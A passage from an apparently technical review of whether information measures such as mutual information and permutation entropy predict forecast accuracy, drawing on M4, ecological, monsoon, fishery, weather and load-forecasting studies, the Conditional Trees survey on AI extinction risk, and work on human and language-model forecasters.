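The component counts suggest a simpler explanation for the gold result than the ratio does. If the eight central assets are little more than one series, they provide roughly as much information as one predictor, with seven more chances to fit noise in the training data. A more varied set of eight is more likely to include something relevant to gold. Variety would then explain the better forecast, and choosing assets with low centrality is only one way to get it. Testing random sets of eight, and sets chosen for low correlation among their members, would show whether centrality has any effect of its own.

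Silver alone might also account for much of the gap. Its price responds to much of the same news as gold's, and in the first test both silver prices were in every peripheral set. One could easily check this by removing them from the peripheral group or adding them to the central one.

The time of day at which each market records its price could also matter. If the London gold price was set some hours before New York silver futures closed, yesterday's silver price would reflect news that yesterday's gold price did not, and the next recorded change in gold would partly reflect that news. Silver would then improve the forecast of gold, but a trader could not profit from it, because gold would already be trading at a different price by the time silver closed. This would not explain why the direction of silver futures was 61.67% predictable.

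Xu and Zhao compared central and peripheral predictors only for gold, a metal outside the cluster of share indices. For the other targets, they used all 36 remaining assets. Someone forecasting the Canadian index with only the least central predictors would start with silver and leave out most other share indices, and the gold results don't show whether that would help.

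## Field studies comparing information measures with forecast accuracy

The gold study compared two groups of predictors in two periods, too few cases to show whether an information measure tracks forecast accuracy in general. Other researchers have made the comparison across hundreds or thousands of series. Most of them ask which *series* are easy to forecast, but someone screening candidates needs to know which *predictors* will help forecast one series. Studies that rank series find that information measures are related to forecast accuracy, but the relationship is often weak and depends heavily on how one measures forecast error. Few studies test the ranking of predictors directly, and the clearest success comes from long records with little noise.

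### Monthly series from the M4 competition

Catt's theory paper on forecastability profiles also reports results from a companion study. Catt used only the training data to estimate the information shared by past and future values in more than 42,000 series. For five of six sampling frequencies, this information had a rank correlation of −0.41 to −0.72 with the percentage error of later forecasts, so series with more information tended to have smaller errors.

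In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) finds a much weaker relationship, using 47,992 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition that cover business, finance, industry and population. The last 18 months of each series are the test set. For each horizon h, Catt estimates the mutual information between a value and the value h months later, taking the median of three KSG estimates with 3, 5 and 10 neighbours. The baseline is the absolute autocorrelation, the size of the ordinary correlation between the same pairs of values.

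Catt measures error by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the size of the forecast error by the average absolute change over twelve months in the training data. Exponential smoothing fits a level, trend and seasonal pattern to each series. N-BEATS is a neural network that learns from all the series together. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.

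| Forecasting method | Rank correlation of accuracy with mutual information | Rank correlation of accuracy with autocorrelation | Median MASE, tenth of series with least information | Median MASE, tenth with most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| N-BEATS | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Seasonal naive | −0.104 | −0.120 | 0.84 | 1.24 |

A rank correlation of 0.126 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ranks. Of two series picked at random, the one with more information will have the smaller N-BEATS error about 54% of the time. With the earlier correlations of 0.41 to 0.72, that figure would be roughly 64% to 76%.

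The gap between the extreme tenths looks more impressive, at 29% for exponential smoothing and 37% for N-BEATS. Both descriptions are correct, because the error in a single month depends a good deal on chance, which weakens any correlation across single series, while a median over thousands of series removes most of that effect. Such a difference could help someone allocate staff across a large portfolio, but it would be of little use in deciding whether one particular series is worth modelling.

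Mutual information has only a small advantage over autocorrelation, but Catt used enough series to rule out chance. The advantage appears from the fourth or fifth month onward. In simulated series with linear relationships, the two measures ranked series equally well. When Catt distorted the values while preserving their order, the rank correlation with the true information was 0.67 for mutual information and 0.52 for autocorrelation.

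Estimation error probably isn't the main reason for the weak results. In simulated series of 240 months, the average error was 0.027 nats, while the typical M4 series has 1.3 to 1.6 nats of information one month ahead. Longer series tended to have higher estimates, but their forecasts were no more accurate, and adjusting for length raised the two positive correlations only to 0.13 and 0.14.

The values are so high, equivalent for normal variables to a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 between one month and the next, because Catt did not remove trends or difference the data. Catt's reason is that the models forecast levels, so they can exploit a persistent level or trend. That is reasonable for predicting the size of the errors. But, as with the gold price, a lot of information about the level may leave no room to improve on a no-change forecast. Catt doesn't test how much room there is, which a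 forecaster would want to know before spending time on a better model.

### How the choice of error measure affects the result

Percentage error depends on the level of a series. A temperature forecast of 12°C when the actual value is 10°C is wrong by 20%, but the same forecast in kelvins is wrong by 0.7%. The mutual information between past and future temperatures is identical on both scales.

This could create a strong correlation across unrelated series. National totals tend to be smooth and to change by only a few per cent a year, while the sales of a single product can double or halve. The totals will often have both more information and smaller percentage errors, but the errors are smaller partly because the movements are small relative to the level. Catt abandoned the symmetric percentage error for other reasons. It treats forecasts that are too high differently from those that are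 too low, and it can reward bad forecasts.

MASE removes the effect of the level but causes a different problem. Consider AR(1) series again, and suppose the forecaster knows the coefficient φ. The best forecast h months ahead has a mean squared error of 1 − φ^(2h) times the variance of the series. The average squared change over twelve months is 2(1 − φ^12) times the same variance. The expected MASE is therefore

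√[ (1 − φ^(2h)) / (2(1 − φ^12)) ].

| φ | Information at 1 month (nats) | MASE at 1 month | MASE at 6 months | Information at 18 months (nats) | MASE at 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.16 |

One month ahead, series with more information have a lower MASE. Six months ahead, the MASE is 0.71 for every value of φ. At longer horizons, series with more information have a higher MASE, even though each forecast is the best possible. This is because a persistent series changes little in twelve months, which makes the denominator of the MASE small.

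Real series also differ in their trends and seasonal patterns, so the M4 results need not follow this formula. In fact, the correlation was positive at all 18 horizons for exponential smoothing and N-BEATS, though strongest at short horizons. The denominator explains why the seasonal naive method has a negative correlation. A strongly seasonal series has small twelve-month changes in training, and dividing by them inflates the error. When Catt used a no-change forecast instead, the correlation was positive (0.077).

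The earlier correlations with percentage error therefore probably overstate how well information predicts accuracy, and those with MASE may understate it. A fairer comparison would divide the squared error by the variance of the series, because this ratio is e^(−2I) at every horizon for a stationary normal series. But trending series have no fixed variance, so this would work for them only after differencing.

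### Ecological series

Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series*, found a stronger relationship in 461 laboratory and field records of animal and other populations. They used permutation entropy, which measures how varied the ups and downs of a series are. One ranks the values within every run of three successive points, then calculates the entropy of the resulting orders. There are six possible orders, so dividing by log 6 gives a score between 0 and 1.

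They illustrate this with the values 6, 9, 11, 6, 8, 13, 5 and 3. Among the six runs of three consecutive values, two patterns appear twice and two appear once, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits and a score of 0.74. A series that only rises scores 0, and random numbers score close to 1. For the real data, Pennekamp and colleagues gave more weight to runs with large movements so that small measurement errors would matter less.

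The researchers fitted non-linear models to the first two-thirds of each series and forecast the rest. They measured accuracy as the root mean squared error divided by the range of the observed values. Permutation entropy accounted for 21% of the variation in this measure, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. The length of the series accounted for 18%, and together all the characteristics they considered accounted for 35%.

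Some of the effect of length may be arithmetic. The shortest series had 30 values, which leaves 10 for the test, and the longest had 197, which leaves about 66. Ten independent normal values have an average range of 3.1 standard deviations, while 66 have an average range of 4.7. A forecaster who always predicts the true average would therefore score about 0.32 on the short series and 0.21 on the long one, even though the typical error is the same size in both.

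Pennekamp and colleagues also simulated a simple model in which next year's population depends only on this year's. Forecast error generally rose with permutation entropy as the population's behaviour became more chaotic. Measurement errors scattered the results but preserved this relationship. Large random shocks to the population itself, which carry over into later years, mostly hid the relationship.

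Permutation entropy can also miss an obvious pattern. Suppose a population alternates between two levels, with tiny random variations. If each run of three uses every second value, the values are nearly equal and their order is random, so the score is close to 1 even though the series is very easy to forecast. Using successive values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the first and third values in each run are still nearly equal.

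### The Asian monsoon

Seasonal climate forecasts provide a test of mutual information against a simpler measure, the signal-to-noise ratio. *Information-based potential predictability of the Asian summer monsoon in a coupled model* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2012) used a climate model's retrospective forecasts of the summers from 1981 to 2008. For each summer and starting month, the model produced 15 forecasts from slightly different initial conditions, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the model's forecast is.

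The signal-to-noise ratio divides the variance of the average forecast from year to year by the average variance among the 15 forecasts. Mutual information, for normal distributions, is

½ [ ln(variance over all years) − average of ln(variance among the 15 forecasts) ].

Mutual information averages the logarithms of the variances, while the signal-to-noise ratio averages the variances themselves. The two measures give the same ranking if the spread is the same every year, but mutual information is higher if the spread varies, because it also reflects knowledge of which years are more uncertain.

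Yang and colleagues compared mutual information and the signal-to-noise ratio with forecast accuracy at points across the monsoon region. They measured accuracy as the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal. The two measures did equally well for winds, where the spread varied little. For rainfall, where it varied more, the signal-to-noise ratio's correlation with accuracy was about 0.1 higher than mutual information's.

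This result is expected in theory, as in the earlier example of predictors X1 and X2, because knowing when a forecast is uncertain does not improve its correlation or its squared error. Mutual information might have performed better under a score such as log loss, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

They also scored the forecasts by squared error. Across all the points, mutual information was not significantly related to this score. The relationship became significant when they kept only the points where the forecast was at least as good as the long-term average. This is weak evidence because they selected the points by forecast accuracy, and a forecaster cannot know in advance where the model will fail.

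Both measures use only the model's own forecasts, not observations, so they describe how predictable the model's climate is. For rainfall, they still showed some predictability at long lead times, but actual accuracy had almost vanished for forecasts starting more than two months ahead.

### Telling good forecasts from bad ones in advance

Yang and colleagues then asked whether information measures could be used to identify the more reliable forecasts of the same target. They calculated each forecast's relative entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution and the distribution over all years. The average relative entropy over all forecasts is the mutual information. The targets were two wind indices, one for the South Asian monsoon and one for the East Asian.

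| | South Asian index | East Asian index |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of relative entropy with the size of the error | 0.19 | Not significant |
| Correlation of relative entropy with a forecast's contribution to overall accuracy | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy of forecasts with below-median relative entropy | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of forecasts with above-median relative entropy | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The first row has the wrong sign for the South Asian index, because more informative forecasts had slightly larger errors. The remaining rows, which measure accuracy by correlation, look much better. Relative entropy is high mainly when the forecast is far from normal, as in years with strong El Niño or La Niña events. These forecasts also contribute most to a correlation if they have the right sign, even if their errors are no smaller. Part of the relationship between relative entropy and correlation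 therefore comes from the way correlation is calculated.

Relative entropy can still be useful to a farmer who mainly cares whether the monsoon will be unusually weak or strong, because the forecasts gave more guidance on this when relative entropy was high. It is not a reliable guide to how large the error will be. The sample also covered only 28 summers, and relative entropy was very high in just four of them for each index.

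### Forecasts of the Pacific saury catch

Baba and Matsuishi (2014), in *Evaluation of the predictability of fishing forecasts using information theory*, treated published forecasts as predictors and measured their mutual information with the outcomes. The forecasts came from Japanese fishery researchers, who predicted whether catches or stocks of Pacific saury would rise, remain stable or fall, or whether catches would be large, medium or small.

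| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Mutual information (bits) | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term change | 34 | 0.586 | 73.5% |
| Short-term level | 33 | 0.316 | 57.6% |
| Long-term change | 36 | 0.232 | 58.3% |

Baba and Matsuishi point out that the two scores rank the last two forecasts differently, but both differences are small. The hit rates are practically equal, at 57.6% (19 of 33) and 58.3% (21 of 36). The difference in mutual information is small compared with the sampling error, which is about 0.1 bits for the short-term level forecast. Each mutual information figure is also inflated by roughly 0.08 bits, according to the formula for binned data given earlier. The data support only the conclusion that the short-term change forecast was probably the best of the three.

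An invented example in the same paper shows more clearly how the scores can differ. A forecaster names the right category half the time, but says "1" whenever the outcome will be 3 and "3" whenever it will be 1. This forecast has 1.36 bits of information, twice as much as another forecast that is right 80% of the time. As with the overreacting barometer forecasts, only a reader who has learned to translate the forecasts can use all of that information.

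### Choosing predictors for one series

The studies so far show whether information measures are related to forecast accuracy across series, places or forecasts. Such a relationship doesn't show that a measure ranks predictors correctly. A measure could separate smooth national statistics from erratic product sales and still fail to identify which of two economic indicators improves a sales forecast. To test this, researchers would need to keep the target and model fixed, change only the predictors, and compare the errors.

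Garland, James and Bradley (2016), in *Leveraging information storage to select forecast-optimal parameters for delay-coordinate reconstructions*, come closest to such a test, although their candidate predictors were all past values of the target. They had to choose how many past values to use and how far apart to space them. For each of 700 combinations, they could estimate the mutual information between the chosen past values, taken together, and the next value. They then forecast by finding a similar stretch in the past and using what had followed it.

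The study compared three ways of choosing which past values to use in a forecast. The standard rules select past values that do not duplicate one another and are numerous enough to describe the system. The information method selects the past values that together have the most mutual information with the next value. The third method tries every combination and keeps the one with the smallest forecast error. Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) here is the forecast error divided by the average change from one step to the next.

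| Series | MASE, standard rules | MASE, most information | MASE, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated atmosphere, 22 variables | 0.379 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Simulated atmosphere, 47 variables | 1.007 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Lorenz's three-variable model | 0.222 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Intensity of a laser | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.054 |

The information method found the best combination, or one close to it, in all four cases. It took a few seconds for each series, compared with about 30 hours for the full search. In the first simulation, the standard rules chose eight values spaced 26 steps apart, which gave 3.5 nats of information, while the information method chose the two most recent values, which gave 5.3 nats.

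The comparison with the standard rules is less impressive than it looks, because researchers developed those rules to describe the shape of a system's behaviour, not to forecast it. A stronger baseline would be to choose the combination that forecasts best on a held-out part of the training data. The comparison with the combination that did best on the test data is more informative, because a forecaster could not have identified that combination in advance.

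Garland and colleagues also found that some combinations of past values carried a lot of information but forecast badly. These combinations used few values, spaced far apart, so two different states of the system could look alike. This misled a forecasting method that searches for similar stretches of data. The method could not use all of the information, and adding another past value helped.

It is unclear how far these results apply to business or economic forecasts. The simulated series had 50,000 values and no noise, so the past almost completely determined the next value. Estimating 5 nats from 50,000 values is a different task from distinguishing 0.01 nats from 0.02 nats using 200 values. The KSG estimator and the forecasting method both rely on near neighbours, so they may agree more closely than the estimator would with a regression.

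### Weather and electricity demand

In *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning*, Iwase and Takenawa (2026) corrected official forecasts of rain, temperature and wind at 18 sites in Japan. Using the surrounding area as well as the site itself gave them 5,702 candidate predictors. They trained on data from 2019 to 2021, chose settings using data from 2022 and tested on data from 2023.

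The researchers first removed near-duplicates among the variables from the surrounding area. When two variables had a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9, they dropped the later one in the list, which left between 236 and 869 predictors at each site. They then ranked the rest in three ways: by correlation with the target, by mutual information with it, and by how much each variable reduced the error inside the forecasting model. This is a good design for comparing the measures because the data and the type of model stay the same.

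Iwase and Takenawa attribute their lowest errors, at many sites and lead times, to combining data from the surrounding area with correlation-based pruning. The pruning only removes predictors that repeat others, without using the forecast target. This suggests that with thousands of overlapping variables, removing redundancy may matter more than choosing between correlation and mutual information.

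In electricity forecasting, simple correlation is still common. *Short-Term Electricity-Load Forecasting by Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, lists seven example studies that chose outside variables by ordinary correlation, four that used rank correlation, and five that used the maximum information coefficient, a binning method that searches for the bins with the highest mutual information. These counts don't show which measure leads to more accurate forecasts, and a study that reports a good forecast after using one measure doesn't show that another would have done worse.

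*Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) uses the mRMR rule to rank 38 variables that might explain French electricity demand around the 2022 energy crisis. Temperature came first, followed by an index of how many people were at work, based on mobile phone data, and then the time of year. The ranking helps explain why the phone data improved the forecasts, but testing mRMR itself would require comparison with forecasts whose predictors were chosen in other ways.

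### When the relationship changes

All these measures describe the period the data came from, but a forecast relies on the relationship continuing. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) argues that mRMR and similar methods can select variables that don't influence demand, and whose relationship with it may not hold when conditions change. For example, the number of employed people may predict office electricity use well until many of them start working from home.

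Suppose the barometer in the example stops being related to rain, so that the chance of rain is 25% after every reading. A forecaster who still gives a 40% chance after a falling reading and 10% after a steady or rising one has an expected log loss of 0.914 bits a day. Ignoring the barometer would give 0.811 bits, so using it now makes the forecast worse by 0.103 bits a day, whereas it used to improve the forecast by 0.091.

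Estimating mutual information from the whole record can hide a change in the relationship. If the relationship held for the first half of the record and then disappeared, the chance of rain over the whole record is 32.5% after a falling reading and 17.5% otherwise. The mutual information is then 0.022 bits, about a quarter of its original value. This value describes neither half well, and the forecaster can't tell from it that the barometer no longer works.

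If the relationship reverses instead, so that rain follows 10% of falling readings and 40% of the others, recalculating the mutual information regularly won't reveal the change. The barometer would still provide exactly 0.091 bits of information, because mutual information does not depend on the direction of the relationship. But a forecaster who kept using the old probabilities would do 0.296 bits a day worse than one who ignored the barometer. Checking recent forecast errors would reveal the problem.

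One could estimate the information separately for several periods, but shorter periods make the estimates less reliable. With 100 days of barometer readings, the standard error is about 0.05 bits, so a fall from 0.09 to 0.05 could easily be chance. From 2001, researchers surveyed saury by trawl before each season, and Baba and Matsuishi report that the long-term forecast's information rose from 0.237 bits in 1972–2000 to 0.642 in 2001–2009. The later period has only nine forecasts, and pairing them at random with the nine outcomes would still give an average estimate of 0.47 bits. The survey may well have improved the forecasts, but most of the 0.642 bits could be an effect of the small sample.

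## Information and noise in human forecasts

Some forecasts, such as whether a new technology will cause a particular disaster, have no data series behind them, so the probabilities have to come from people. Mutual information can be calculated from these probabilities as it can from any others, and forecasters use it to choose which early indicators to ask about. A related method treats a person's forecasts as the predictor and separates the variation that is related to events from the variation that isn't.

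### How much an indicator is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. An earlier indicator has a 30% chance of occurring, and the forecaster would move to 24% if it occurs and to 4% if it doesn't. These numbers fit together, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. The uncertainty about the event is 0.469 bits today. It would be 0.795 bits if the indicator occurs and 0.242 bits if it doesn't, so the expected information is

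0.469 − (0.3 × 0.795 + 0.7 × 0.242) = 0.061 bits,

or 13% of the uncertainty.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new forecast and the old one gives the same figure when averaged. It is 0.118 bits if the indicator occurs and 0.037 bits if it doesn't, and the weighted average is 0.061 bits. The two calculations agree only on average. If the indicator occurs, the divergence is positive even though the uncertainty goes up.

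Dramatic indicators often score poorly because they are unlikely. One that would raise the forecast to 90% but has only a 1% chance of occurring provides 0.026 bits, less than half as much as the indicator above.

### The Conditional Trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, applied this measure to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with exceptional forecasting records. Each named events that would change their estimate, and the team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on these questions, and five colleagues of the researchers, standing in for the experts, ranked them. The team then chose a shorter list,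 mostly of questions that scored well with one group or the other, and asked for more careful forecasts from the same eight superforecasters and from 11 experts, who each answered only some of the questions.

For each question, a forecaster gave the probability of extinction, the probability of the indicator, and the probability of extinction if the indicator occurs. These three determine the probability of extinction if the indicator doesn't occur. McCaslin and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals mutual information under the forecaster's own probabilities. A footnote incorrectly equates the divergence for a single outcome with the fall in entropy; the example above shows that they can differ. They then divide the question's value by the entropy of the extinction question, so that forecasters who start with very different probabilities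 can be compared.

| Indicator | Year | Chance, according to superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking or similar | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
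| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned with human aims | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%. A forecaster who starts there has 0.025 bits of uncertainty, and the top question would remove about 0.0016 bits of it. The experts' average was 16.8%. For a forecaster who starts at that probability, the last question in the table would provide about 0.096 bits, roughly as much as the barometer provides about rain.

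The two groups would also update in opposite directions on that last question. If no capable and aligned system existed by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed such a world would have no very capable AI at all. An indicator's score therefore depends on the beliefs of the person who gave the probabilities, and it can be high even if everyone is wrong about the indicator.

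With so few people, one answer can decide a ranking. One superforecaster gave the second indicator a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That removes 25% of this person's uncertainty, compared with an average reduction of about 0.5% for the other seven. In the quick round two months earlier, the same person's answers gave a reduction of 1.8%. Across all the questions for 2030, the scores from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.03. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, but it was only 0.1 to 0.4 for the questions with low scores.

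McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. For 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Without the one extreme answer, the ratio would be about six. Part of the gap may come from how the questions were selected, since a few of theirs were included because the same superforecasters had already scored them highly, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. For 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

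Scores for single indicators can't be added together if the indicators overlap, as the two barometers do. Seven superforecasters therefore gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four leading indicators. If all four occurred, their estimate of extinction would rise almost elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall to about a third of its starting value. But the average starting estimate had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, mainly because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2%. Events in the intervening months may explain the change, or the exercise may have changed people's minds.

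### When the probabilities don't fit together

People find conditional probabilities difficult. Many of the forecasters at first gave answers that implied extinction and the indicator together were more likely than extinction alone. In the example above, someone would make this mistake by answering 40% instead of 24%, because 0.3 × 40% is 12%, which is more than the 10% chance of the event. The survey prompted people to revise such answers.

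Asking for both conditional probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the forecaster says 24% and 8%, the implied chance of the event is 12.8%, which contradicts the 10%. The drop in entropy and the expected divergence are then no longer mutual information, and they disagree. The drop in entropy is −0.05 bits, which makes the indicator look harmful, while the expected divergence is +0.04 bits, which makes it look useful.

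Even coherent answers only predict how participants will react when an indicator resolves. The first indicators in the study resolve around 2030, and the series that Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened to the public runs until July 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again as indicators resolve, to see whether they update as they expected to.

Market prices can be used instead of stated conditional probabilities. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write indicator questions for 293 events on Polymarket, a site where people bet on news. The researchers compared the market's average probability for the event over the 24 hours before the indicator resolved with its average over the 24 hours after. Each comparison gives the divergence only for the outcome that occurred, such as the 0.118 bits or the 0.037 bits in the example.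 The average of these divergences over many questions estimates the mutual information if prices are well calibrated and respond only to the indicator.

Prices also move for other reasons, and a divergence is never negative, so even an irrelevant indicator gets a positive score. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007 bits. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016, and only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Picking the best hour in hindsight would have scored 0.129. The design excludes the newest models because their training data might include the outcomes.

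Whether an indicator is new to the market matters as much as its subject. In a market on the return of jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model's indicator was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest *and* charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by 0.002 bits, because traders had already mostly taken them into account.

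Dai and colleagues then gave the indicators and their outcomes to other language models. The indicators from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced those models' average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176. Across the eight question writers, higher information scores were associated with better forecasts (a correlation of 0.65), but GPT-5.4's questions helped only a little despite having the third-highest score. Many of them concerned announcements, which can move a market without providing much information about the outcome.

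### A forecaster as a predictor

The same reasoning applies to the people who make the forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, imagine that an event happens when a hidden quantity Z* is above zero. A forecaster forms an impression Z of this quantity and turns it into a probability. Both are normally distributed, and Z* has a variance of 1. The model has three parts:

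bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

Bias makes a forecaster's probabilities too high or too low in general. Information and noise make up the variation in those probabilities. When a forecaster weighs the evidence correctly, the variance of the forecasts equals their covariance with the outcomes, because the forecasts move only as far as the outcomes justify. Any further movement counts as noise.

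Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, where the target is two heads. Someone who sees the first toss forecasts 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. These forecasts have a variance of 0.0625 and the same covariance with the outcome, so the noise is zero. Another person sees the first toss and the toss of an unrelated coin, believes these two tosses decide the outcome, and forecasts 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. The covariance is still 0.0625, but the variance is 0.1875, so the noise is 0.125.

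This noise is different from the predictor noise H(X|Y). The first forecaster has none of this noise, but H(X|Y) is still 0.689 bits, because when the result isn't two heads, the forecast may have been either 0% or 50%. An information-to-noise ratio would count those bits against the forecaster, who has made no mistake.

### Raw and recalibrated forecasts

A fitted model can learn to give a noisy input little weight, so the main effect of the noise is that the model needs some extra data. But a decision maker who receives a probability from a person usually acts on it without adjusting it.

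| Forecaster | Squared error, forecasts as given | Squared error, after recalibration | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Sees the first toss | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.311 |
| Also trusts the unrelated toss | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.074 |

Taken at face value, the third person's forecasts are worse than no information. But someone with a record of them would learn that the event happens 50% of the time after a forecast of "100%" and about 17% of the time after "0%", and would then forecast better than by always saying 25%. Recalibration cannot recover all the information from the first toss, because the unrelated toss has hidden part of it.

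In the model by Satopää and colleagues, a forecaster who knew how noisy their own impressions were would shrink each one towards the average, multiplying its distance from the average by

information / (information + noise).

The resulting forecasts would look free of noise but would contain less information, equal to the original amount multiplied by this same factor. Satopää and colleagues therefore have to assume that people are unaware of their noise. Otherwise, the researchers could not tell a noisy forecaster who corrects for noise from a poorly informed one.

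### What training and teaming changed

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from a tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people forecast events such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership. The organisers randomly assigned some people to a course in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams that could discuss their forecasts. They also picked the top 2% each year as superforecasters and put them in teams of their own. The main results use forecasts on 87 to 191 questions, made 30 days before each question closed.

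The table divides the fall in average squared error among the three parts, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected error.

| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
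| Superforecaster teams instead of ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Reduced noise accounts for more than four-fifths of the gain from training and about half of the gain from teaming. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce bias. The last row is weaker evidence about causes, because superforecasters were selected for their accuracy.

Untrained individuals had an information level of 0.34 and a noise level of 0.91, so the right correction would have shrunk their impressions to about a quarter of their distance from the average. Superforecasters had an information level of 0.60 and a noise level of 0.28, so the right correction would have shrunk theirs to about two-thirds. The untrained individuals' squared error was 0.21, compared with roughly 0.15 for a forecaster who gave the overall frequency of change, about 19%, for every question, although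 nobody knew that frequency beforehand.

Each part's share of the credit depends on the order in which the parts are changed, because more information helps little when noise is high but a good deal once the noise is gone. Satopää and colleagues average over all six orders. Among trained forecasters, teams had an information level of 0.45 and individuals 0.31, but this large difference accounts for only 3.8 points in the table.

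"Noise" in this model also includes overconfidence. The forecaster who says 70% after a falling barometer and 5% otherwise follows a fixed rule, but the forecasts vary more than the weather justifies. By the simple arithmetic of the coin example, over half of their variance would count as noise. Training people to avoid extreme probabilities would then reduce measured noise, even if their judgments were no more consistent. Recalibration can remove this kind of noise completely.

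Averaging several people's forecasts removes some of the random error, and it doesn't require a record of their past accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

Two of the same researchers later helped apply the model to AI forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy with a different score. On 965 new questions, the copies trained on log loss and squared error had almost the same squared error, at 0.1653 and 0.1648 respectively, compared with 0.1861 before training. The log-loss copy improved partly by becoming less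 noisy, while the squared-error copy gained more information but reduced its noise very little. Repeating the training twice more for these two scores gave the same contrast. Turtel and colleagues note that someone who can average repeated forecasts may accept a noisy forecaster, while someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer the less noisy one.
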